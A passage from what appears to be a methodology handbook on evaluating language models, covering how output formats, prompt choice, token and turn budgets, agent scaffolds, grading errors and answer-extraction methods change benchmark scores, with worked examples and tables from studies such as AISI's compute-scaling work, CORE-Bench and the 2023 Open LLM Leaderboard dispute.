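Software can extract an answer more easily from a labelled field than from a paragraph, so many evaluators require JSON or a similar format. They can ask for the format in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating any token that would break the format.

Tam and colleagues reported that restricting the format of a model's answer hurt its reasoning, and that stricter formats generally hurt more. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in ordinary text and 49.3% when the prompt specified JSON fields. Claude 3 Haiku's score fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's barely changed. On classification tasks, JSON often did no harm and sometimes helped.

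Some of these losses did not come from worse reasoning. Tam and colleagues' error table lists 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K as unreadable, which could account for most of its drop in score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were almost always readable, so its drop needs another explanation. On the last-letter task, every reply it wrote in JSON mode (a setting that makes the output valid JSON) gave the answer before the reasoning, as in the third template for Ana's shopping.

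Kurt objected that the structured and unstructured tests had used different prompts. He rewrote the JSON prompt with a matching example and a reasoning field before the answer, then enforced the format. Llama-3-8B scored 78% on GSM8K with enforced structure and 77% without it. On the last-letter task, it scored 77% with enforced structure and 73% without it. Kurt's company sells the enforcement technique, and the four-point difference on the last-letter task is only six answers out of 150. Still, the rerun shows that enforcing a format doesn't have to lower scores much.

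Later experiments separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. The request alone lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 showed it without enforcement. These results support Tam and colleagues' claim that formats can lower performance, and Kurt's claim that the prompt causes most of the loss.

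Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a mathematical reason why enforcement should be harmless under certain conditions. Take a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning, and let P be the probability that the model then writes the correct answer in the required form. At each token t of that answer, let Z_t be the share of probability on tokens that the format allows. Blocking the others and rescaling gives

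probability with enforcement = P / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T)

Blocking tokens that break the required form never lowers the probability of a correct answer in that form, because the probability of each remaining token is divided by Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens, which is at most 1. Suppose one token decides the outcome, and the model gives 60% to the correct answer, 15% to wrong answers in the right form and 25% to replies that break the form. Blocking the last group raises the correct answer's probability to 60/75, or 80%.

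The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer and leaves the reasoning unchanged, but the second assumption can fail. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another labelled format, on GPT-5.4 nano, its maths score fell by 59 points because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of doing the calculation. In *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model turned requests into calendar entries. The entries were always valid, but enforcing the format cut the share of correct ones from 91.5% to 48.0%, mostly because the meeting lengths were wrong. Blocking invalid tokens should not affect a model that already produces valid entries, so the enforced format was probably narrower than the validity check, for example in its spacing or field order.

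The size of the required output format also affects scores. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested several JSON layouts on 100 hard maths problems. GPT-4o scored 17.0% with only an answer field and 58.7% with an added field for reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3% with the same two-field layout but 55.3% with a long layout containing many nested fields. In a related test of the long layout, about half of Haiku's replies hit the token limit, and raising the limit reversed most of the drop in score.

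Performance drops less in stronger models. Lee and colleagues found little or no drop from the request alone in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. In Fan's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition maths, a difference that was not statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first seemed unaffected, scoring 93% under the long layout, but it scored 60% and 63% in two later reruns. Fan attributes the lower scores to a change in the commercial service, which is possible, but the reruns still weaken the claim that the model is unaffected.

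The most reliable remedy is to let the model answer freely and then ask it to copy the answer into the required format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, this two-step method did significantly better than the one-step version in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in two.

### A procedure for choosing a prompt

For an ordinary benchmark, a short search should be enough.

1. Split the questions before writing any prompts. Use one group to develop prompts, a second to choose between them and a third for the final score. If the benchmark is too small to divide, take the first two groups from similar questions elsewhere.

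2. Start with four prompts: the benchmark's standard one, a plain one that states the task and the form of the last line, the plain one with a request to reason first, and that one with two or three worked examples. The examples should match the real questions in form and include reasoning. For a model that reasons by default, keep the version without a request to reason, since it may do just as well. If the software needs JSON, add the two-step version.

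3. Read a few dozen wrong answers from the development questions. Yang and Li distinguish failures of knowledge, failures caused by a lack of room, and failures to understand the instructions or format. A better prompt can repair only the last kind. If the model doesn't know the chemistry, or its reply stops halfway, more rewriting is wasted effort.

4. Use an optimiser only if misunderstandings remain after the obvious repairs, or if the model is small and does not reason by default. Run the search separately for each model, with the same budget. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned for one model did not reliably help others, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a handwritten chain-of-thought prompt. Keep the original prompt among the candidates, because three of five runs of one search method in Yang and Li's study ended with a prompt that scored about 0.13 on a task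 where the original scored 0.67.

5. Decide in advance when to stop. Run the best prompt several times on the validation questions to see how much its score varies, and stop when two rounds of changes in a row fail to beat it by more than that. Even a steady lead may be partly luck, as with the 200 equally good prompts described earlier. A fixed limit also works, such as the three rounds in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026). Someone trying to rule out a dangerous ability should search for much longer.

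6. Run the winner and the standard prompt once each on the final questions, and report both scores.

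## Giving the model enough tokens, attempts and tools

Even when the prompt is well chosen, test software can end a model's reply before it reaches an answer. The software may stop the reply after a set number of tokens (an output limit) or as soon as the model writes a particular string of characters (a stop sequence). Stop sequences helped with older models, which tended to answer one question and then invent the next. But if the string is a line break and the model sets out its working line by line, the software cuts off everything after the first line. Agents usually have a limit on the number of turns (each an action and its result) or on the time for the whole task. Under a time limit, a slow server or a weak machine can lower the score.

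Verma's GSM8K experiment, described earlier, also tried output limits between the extremes of eight and 1,024 tokens.

| Output limit (tokens) | Replies that hit the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

A score of 0.08% would make anyone suspect a fault, but the 256-token run's 52% is more likely to mislead because it is believable for a small model. An evaluator who doesn't count the cut-off replies has no reason to doubt it. Some cut-off replies still earned marks, though, because only 40.8% of replies finished within 256 tokens, so at least a tenth of all replies must have stated the right answer before the cut-off.

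### Reasoning and answer share one allowance

A reasoning model's output limit usually covers both its working and its answer. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, give the resulting failure a formal definition. If B is the token limit, r the length of the reasoning and a the length of the answer, a reply overflows when

r = B and a = 0

The model spends the whole allowance on reasoning and returns an empty answer, which the marking code treats like any other wrong answer.

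Verma also ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and a limit of 256 tokens. On average, the reasoning used all 256 tokens and left none for the answer. The score was 8.4%, against 51.55% at the same limit in the run above. The 8.4% presumably comes from correct numbers that the extraction rule found in the unfinished reasoning. The same token limit therefore leaves a reasoning model less room to answer than an ordinary model.

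*What Broke & Why* (2026), another of Verma's handbooks, traces such results to limits copied from tests of non-reasoning models. Even a deliberately chosen limit can be too low. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) tested a question-answering system built on Qwen3.8-27B and allowed 1,536 tokens per reply because smaller limits had produced empty output, but 42 of 234 replies were still empty. O'Hare reran the affected questions with 4,096 tokens, and all but three then had an answer in both versions of the system. A set of control experiments left at 1,536 tokens lost 36% to 50% of its replies, while a later set with 4,096 tokens and one retry at 8,192 lost 1.8% to 5.4%.

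Some researchers get more complete answers by switching reasoning off. In *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of language and national identity in models' answers, GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases and MiniMax-M2.7 in about 80%. With reasoning off, and a larger token allowance for MiniMax, the figures rose to about 95% and 99%. Switching reasoning off was reasonable for a study of what models say about history, but in a test of mathematical ability, the lack of reasoning would itself cause underestimation.

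A token limit that is slightly too tight can lower scores more than a ban on reasoning. *Broken Chains* (2026) tested models on AIME, an American competition maths exam, while limiting them to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally needed. Gemini scored 67% with no reasoning and 17% with reasoning cut short. At a tenth of the usual tokens, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models scored zero while Grok still scored 83%, so a tight limit can change how models rank as well as lower their scores.

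### When more tokens would not help

Raising the token limit will not turn every cut-off reply into a right answer, because models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. Twist and colleagues ran seven small open reasoning models on six sets of programming tasks with a generous limit of about 32,000 tokens. On several pairings of model and benchmark, more than half the replies still overflowed. Of the overflowing replies, 94% contained a loop, strictly defined as a repeated passage at least 2,000 characters long with at least three full cycles. A model that is looping at 32,000 tokens will probably still be looping at 64,000. Twist and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, so a little randomness might have broken some of the loops.

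Overflow was worst on hard competition problems and rare on simple functions. It also appeared on one task with very short answers, where the model works out what input would produce a given output, so the length of the final program can't fully explain it. Within the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply as the models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Models that overflowed often could get competitive scores with reasoning switched off, because they then produced an answer.

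Reasoning can also stop before the token limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) found that a further-trained Olmo-3-7B left its reasoning unfinished in 78.9% of its GSM8K replies, although none reached the limit. The model produced its end-of-text token before completing its reasoning. A higher limit would not have helped, so an evaluator needs to record why each reply stopped as well as whether it finished.

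In many tests the cut-off rate is too low to matter. In *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of graph problems, 1.2% of replies were cut off at 8,192 tokens, while two versions of its own system differed by 3.8 and 7.0 points. The rate also depends on the questions, so a limit that worked on one benchmark needs checking again on the next. With the same limit of 32,768 tokens, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that fewer than 1% of replies hit the limit on MATH-500, a set of mostly easier competition problems, while reasoning models hit it on 7% to 11% of AIME replies.

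### Larger budgets on seven benchmarks

For an agent, the token budget usually covers the whole run, including everything the model reads. These budgets grow quickly because the model rereads the transcript at each turn. If each turn adds c tokens to the transcript, n turns use roughly

c × (1 + 2 + … + n) = c × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens, so five times as many turns use about 25 times as many tokens. This explains why agent budgets run into the millions, and why an increase from 50 turns to 250 is much bigger than it sounds.

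The most thorough study of these budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, combining new runs of six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks with AISI's existing results on two cybersecurity tests. The study changed the usual protocol in three ways. Each run on the five main benchmarks had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary so that it could keep working. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if an LLM judge found that its last three or more submissions were all equivalent.

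They presented the results as a curve. Let s_i be 1 if run i ever produces a correct submission and 0 if it doesn't, and let κ_i be the number of tokens used when the first correct submission arrives. Then

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = the average of S_i(t) over all N runs

Suppose three of four runs reach a correct answer, after 40,000, 300,000 and 2 million tokens. The success rate is then 25% for a budget of 64,000 tokens, 50% for 1 million and 75% for 5 million. The same long runs give the score for every smaller budget, which saves a lot of money. But a model told it had only 64,000 tokens might use fewer tokens to reach an answer, so the scores for small budgets could be slightly too low.

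For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the usual published budget with the score at their own budget, then averaged the gain across models. Humanity's Last Exam has expert-level questions from many subjects, FrontierMath has very hard maths problems, and HealthBench has medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria. TerminalBench tests work at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software.

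| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget | Gain in points, all runs | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 8.3 ± 7.5 | 15.5 ± 12.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.4 ± 12.8 | 11.9 ± 10.1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 1.2 ± 0.5 |
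| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.5 ± 0.5 |

The spreads on the two largest gains are nearly as big as the gains, so some models benefited far more than others. The FrontierMath figure is also unreliable because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

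The gains are not directly comparable because the budgets grew by different factors. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam was 78 times the usual one, while TerminalBench's was only 1.4 times. Dividing each gain by the number of tenfold increases in budget gives about 12 points per tenfold increase for FrontierMath, 9 for TerminalBench, 6 for Humanity's Last Exam, 1 for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. By this measure, extra tokens help more on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam, and TerminalBench's gain was small mostly because its usual budget was already close to the new one.

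The measured improvement also depends on the token limit used as the starting point. For the two software benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues had to convert time and turn limits into tokens, which gave ranges of 932,000 to 7.3 million for TerminalBench and 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The table uses the top of each range. A later AISI post, *More compute, more capability*, reports an improvement of about 25% on the same benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The two results are compatible, because a test on these benchmarks misses little of the improvement if its limit is near the top of current practice, but a lot if its limit is near the bottom.

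### More ability or more guesses?

An obvious objection to this study is that it let the model submit more than one answer to a task, which exams don't allow. The study counts a run as a success if any submission was correct, and in half the runs the software told the model after each submission whether it was right.

McFadyen and colleagues anticipated some of this. They removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which reward repeated guessing. In the other half of the runs, they told the model only that its answer "has been saved", whether it was right or wrong. Without feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam falls from 15.5 points to 8.3, while the FrontierMath gain barely changes (see table). Feedback therefore accounts for a good part of the improvement on Humanity's Last Exam but little of it on the other benchmarks.

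Even without feedback, a run still counts as successful if any of its submissions is correct. Without feedback, the share of successful runs rose between the first submission and the best cumulative result by 5.3 percentage points on FrontierMath, 8.4 on TerminalBench, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam and 12.7 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Some of these later answers were real corrections, but others may have been lucky alternatives that the model would not have chosen as its final answer.

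A stricter rule would count only the first submission or only the last. McFadyen and colleagues tried both rules on the runs without feedback and describe the results in a footnote, without scores. Success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct answer once they had it. This can only be true of the last submission, because the first scored 12.7 points below the best result. Their findings on repeated and parallel attempts held under all three rules, and a small pilot suggested that a language model could often pick the right submission from the set.

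For an ordinary user, who has no answer key, 8.3 points is a better estimate than 11.9 of the gain from a bigger allowance on Humanity's Last Exam, though it is probably still too high. The larger figure suits tasks where the user can see whether an attempt worked, as an attacker can with a break-in.

Repeated submissions also give an unreliable judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. The judge on Humanity's Last Exam was GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. McFadyen and colleagues had two much stronger models re-mark 2,374 submissions and found only one wrong answer that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, so wrongly accepted answers explain almost none of the gain from repeated submissions.

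### Newer models gain more from large budgets, on some tests

A small budget distorts comparisons more when it lowers some models' scores more than others. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reach higher scores at the largest budgets on nearly every benchmark. They measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and 0 if release date makes no difference. It was 0.87 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where the newer model scored higher in 14 of the 15 pairs that six models form. It was 0.73 on Humanity's Last Exam, 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro and only 0.07 on HealthBench. It was 0.94 for ten models on AISI's set of 71 short hacking challenges.

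To test whether small budgets understate newer models' ability more, it is better to compare how steeply scores rise with tokens than to compare scores at large budgets, since newer models could be better at every budget. Once a model began to succeed at all, each tenfold increase in tokens raised scores more for newer models on the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On the other three benchmarks, the slope had little or no relation to release date. The claim that fixed budgets increasingly understate progress is therefore well supported for long technical tasks and weakly supported elsewhere. All the models in the study now have newer successors, so the budgets it used may no longer be large enough.

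Long tasks suffer most from a fixed budget. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take over it. The relationship is roughly

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^k, with k between 0.7 and 1

An agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. On any fixed token budget, even the most able model will therefore fail at tasks beyond a certain length. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

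The token budget has a large effect on headline figures. On its hacking challenges, AISI estimated that the best models could complete tasks about two hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. The trend in task length over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied only on tests with the smaller budget would have underestimated both the current level of hacking ability and its growth.

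### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

A budget does little for an agent if its tools or instructions hinder it. The best-documented example comes from CORE-Bench, in which an agent must reproduce the results of a published scientific paper using the paper's code and data. In the hardest version, the agent must install the software, run the code and answer questions about the output. A Princeton team runs the benchmark on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard and, until late 2025, tested models there with a standard scaffold called CORE-Agent.

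Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with that scaffold. When the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold, it scored 78%. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025), Sayash Kapoor of the Princeton team confirmed the result and reported that the score rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives the figures for four Claude models.

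| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.5 looked weaker than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, when both ran with CORE-Agent, but it was far ahead with Claude Code. Extra spending doesn't explain the difference, because the Claude Code run with Opus 4.5 cost $87, while the leaderboard lists the model's two CORE-Agent runs, which both scored 42.2%, at $153 and $169.

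Each percentage comes from a single run on 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's advantage with CORE-Agent is four tasks and could be luck, but Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks with Claude Code is very unlikely to be. Kapoor guesses that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed low-level instructions, written for weaker models, may have held a stronger one back. Sonnet 4, an older model, also did better in Claude Code, which is weak evidence that tuning isn't the full explanation.

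### Why the grading failed only when the agents improved

The last 17 points came from the marking. The Princeton team had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should almost always fall. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the textbook interval is about

m ± 5s

This works when results vary from run to run. If the code gives the same number every time, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. An agent then fails if its machine rounds the last decimal place differently, even though it has reproduced the result. In other cases the question was vague, and the grader rejected a sensible reading of it. One task was impossible because its dataset had disappeared from the internet.

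The team accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight tasks after checking them by hand, and dropped the impossible one. That left two failures among 44 tasks.

These faults were there from the start, but they were harder to notice when the team built CORE-Bench. The best agents then scored around 20%, and a grader can only wrongly reject a correct answer if the agent produces one. Suppose the grader would reject correct answers on eight of 45 tasks, and that these tasks are of ordinary difficulty. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks would have between one and two correct answers rejected, alongside 36 real failures, so about one in 23 of its apparent failures would be a grading error. An agent that solves 95% would have between seven and eight correct answers rejected and only two or three real failures, so grading errors would make up about three-quarters of its apparent failures.

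Strong agents also find solutions that the test's designers did not foresee. Kapoor reports that Opus 4.5 often used a correct method that differed slightly from the expected one, and the automatic grader rejected its solution. Weak agents had rarely got far enough to expose the problem. He advises checking the remaining failures by hand once scores pass about 80%. This suggests that an apparent ceiling of 80% or 90% on an old benchmark is weak evidence of a limit in the models.

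### How much does the scaffold usually matter?

CORE-Bench might be an extreme case. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, tested models on all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 minutes per task. CAIS's standard scaffold, Terminus-2, gives the model only a command line. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also reports scores for three OpenAI models with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own programming scaffold.

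| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

The smaller OpenAI models gained 12 to 15 points with Codex CLI, and the largest gained four. CAIS puts the gap for the older GPT-5 at 25%. Anthropic's models matched Anthropic's figures without a special scaffold, and Opus 4.6 beat its developer's score by three points. Which company is ahead depends on which scores are compared. Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by six points on the common scaffold but trails it by four on the developers' own numbers.

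METR, a research organisation, found no such effect. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before one is carried out.

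METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code won in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. Codex won in 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. Earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found no major improvement either. METR worried that Claude Code might need more tokens, since its performance had not clearly levelled off at 8 million, but a rerun with 32 million barely changed the result.

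These null results deserve weight because METR checked for ways its test might be unfair to the commercial scaffolds. Its staff read the transcripts of tasks where those scaffolds did much worse, and rescored some correct answers that the marking code had rejected because of stray spaces or line breaks. Some handicaps probably remained. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, which makes sense in a product but wastes effort in an automated test with no user to reply.

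Switching to Claude Code thus nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench but didn't raise it on METR's tasks. The most likely explanation is that Claude Code was compared with a different scaffold in each case. METR's ReAct is plain and general, whereas CORE-Agent included detailed instructions that may have suited older models better. Terminus-2 is also plain, and it worked well for the Claude models but not for the GPT models. METR's early measurements also suggest that the better scaffold depends on the model, with Opus 4.5 doing better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. An evaluator can't assume that a developer's scaffold will raise the score, or that one standard scaffold will suit all models equally well. Running a sample of tasks with two quite different scaffolds is an inexpensive way to find out whether the choice matters for a given model.

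### Choosing a budget from the curve

The same approach works for tokens. An evaluator can run a sample of tasks with the largest affordable budget, note the token count at each first success, and draw the curve. The question is whether it is still rising at the right-hand edge. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by comparing the score y at the full budget T with the score at half of it:

slope at the limit = (y(T) − y(T/2)) / log₁₀ 2

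The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat any slope below 1 as levelling off. By that rule, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on the hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

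The threshold is stricter than it looks, because in a single run of 100 tasks, one success in the second half of the budget gives a slope of 3.3. A small test therefore needs repeated runs before its slope is very informative.

If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do under that protocol. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on work with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. Further gains can therefore become expensive, since going from 50 to 100 million tokens takes 50 times as many extra tokens as going from 1 to 2 million. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also found that performance on longer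 simulated attacks rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, with no plateau observed.

A flat curve may not show the model's limit. A turn limit or a timeout can flatten the curve while plenty of tokens remain, so the evaluator should check how the runs ended. In the AISI study's runs without feedback, 34.5% of those on TerminalBench used up their tokens, compared with 1.9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all the Humanity's Last Exam runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. More tokens in the same run would not have helped those models much, but starting over sometimes did. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total token budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath it rose by less than three points, and the newest models did slightly worse because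 each run had become too short.

Someone who wants to know whether a task is worth automating can stop raising the budget earlier. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at several budgets. Suppose a $1 attempt succeeds 5% of the time, a $4 attempt 40% and a $16 attempt 50%. The cost per success is $20, $10 and $32 respectively, so $4 is the most economical budget. But the $16 attempt succeeds more often, so an evaluator trying to rule out a dangerous ability should keep raising the budget past the point where the cost per success is lowest.

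For single replies, Verma recommends raising the output limit on a separate set of questions until almost no reply hits it and the score stops changing. If some replies still hit a large limit, a few are worth reading to check for loops. If the problem persists, the benchmark *Seeking in Space* (2026) has a sensible rule. It marks a model's score and leaves it out of the ranking when repetition, timeouts or exhausted limits affect more than 15% of the model's replies in a setting.

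A useful report states the token, time and turn limits, the number of submissions, the scaffold, and the share of runs that hit each limit, so that readers can judge the budget. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked for their seven benchmarks, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn limit. Plotting the curve requires no runs beyond the long ones. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10, so five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000, which is affordable for a serious test, though not for a casual one. An evaluator with less money can publish the curve up to the largest budget they tested and label the last point a lower bound.

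## Reading the answer from the model's output

Even when a model has a clear prompt and plenty of tokens, the scoring software can misread its reply. This can happen even on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is only a letter. Evaluators have three common ways of finding that letter, which don't always give the same result.

### One reply, three readings

Molfese and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about deserts. The options are (A) "dry and grass covered", (B) "lush and tropical", (C) "arid and parched", and (D) "dry, damp, and lush". The reference answer is C. Given no instructions about format, a model writes a few lines about low rainfall and ends, "The most probable answer may be C."

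Likelihood scoring ignores this reply, because it reads the model's probabilities before the model has written anything. The software gives the model the question and the options, adds the word "Answer:", and takes

chosen answer = the option c with the highest P(c | question, options, "Answer:")

where P is the probability of each letter as the next token. In this example the most probable letter is A, so the model gets no credit.

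Pattern matching searches the reply for set phrases, using formulas called regular expressions. Molfese and colleagues wrote 18 patterns after looking at sample replies, tried them in order and used the first match. The patterns cover phrases such as "Answer: C" and "the correct answer is C", but not "may be C", so the software finds no answer and the reply scores zero. Looser patterns cause other errors. For example, a pattern that took the first standalone capital letter would give A as the answer, because the reply begins "A desert environment".

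The third method uses a trained extractor, a language model further trained to find the answer a reply settles on. It reads the question, the options and the reply, and returns either a letter or "no valid answer". *xFinder* (2024) introduced two widely used extractors, with about 500 million and 8 billion parameters, which were right about 97% of the time on the paper's own test. For the desert reply, xFinder returns C, as a human reader would.

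In the same illustration, a second prompt requires the model to reply only with "Answer:" and a letter. The model replies "Answer: D", which is wrong. The strict format makes the reply unambiguous, so all three methods read it as D.

Likelihood scoring can also compare the full text of the options instead of their letters, as in the cloze format described earlier. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers start at a disadvantage. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a testing standard from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compare four ways of scoring an answer a to a question q:

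- no correction: ln P(a | q)
- per token: ln P(a | q) / number of tokens in a
- per character: ln P(a | q) / number of characters in a
- relative to the answer's usual probability: ln (P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:"))

Suppose the right answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 50%, and a wrong answer has one token with a probability of 10%. Without correction, the wrong answer scores higher, at 10% against 6.25%. Averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens puts the right answer ahead, at −0.69 against −2.30. The last formula instead measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase.

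Gu and colleagues tried all four formulas on 15 models. The per-character score was best for every model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, while the last formula was best for every model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. A report of "likelihood scoring" is therefore incomplete unless it names the correction used.

### The 2023 leaderboard dispute

In 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Its users noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the difference to the choice of method by running eight models through three programs: the original code from MMLU's creators, HELM, and the January 2023 version of EleutherAI's harness, which the leaderboard used.

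| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM gave credit only if the model's most probable next token was the right letter, so a model got no credit if some other word was more probable than any of the letters. The harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of an option's letter and text. The prompts also differed slightly (for example, only the harness put the word "Choices" before the options), so the reading method may not explain the whole gap.

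LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower under the harness than under the original code, and fell behind Falcon-40B. The three weakest models scored 7 to 10 points higher, up from close to the 25% that guessing would give. No single correction could have fixed the ranking, because the harness lowered some models' scores and raised others'.

Contributors to the harness rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face updated the leaderboard. Hugging Face staff later said in a forum reply that the old harness had handicapped LLaMA-based models because those models handle spaces differently. Disagreements over MMLU scores continued. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites outside researchers who measured 65.22% where Google's Gemini paper had reported 71.8%, and criticizes developers for often publishing too little about their prompts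 for others to repeat their tests.

### How pattern matching hid the benefit of reasoning

The leaderboard programs read probabilities or a single token. Molfese and colleagues studied what happens when models write longer replies. They ran eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,700 questions of MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. They used four prompts: a plain one with no required format, one that asked for reasoning followed by "Answer:" and a letter, one that asked only for "Answer:" and a letter, and one with five solved examples. The average scores were as follows.

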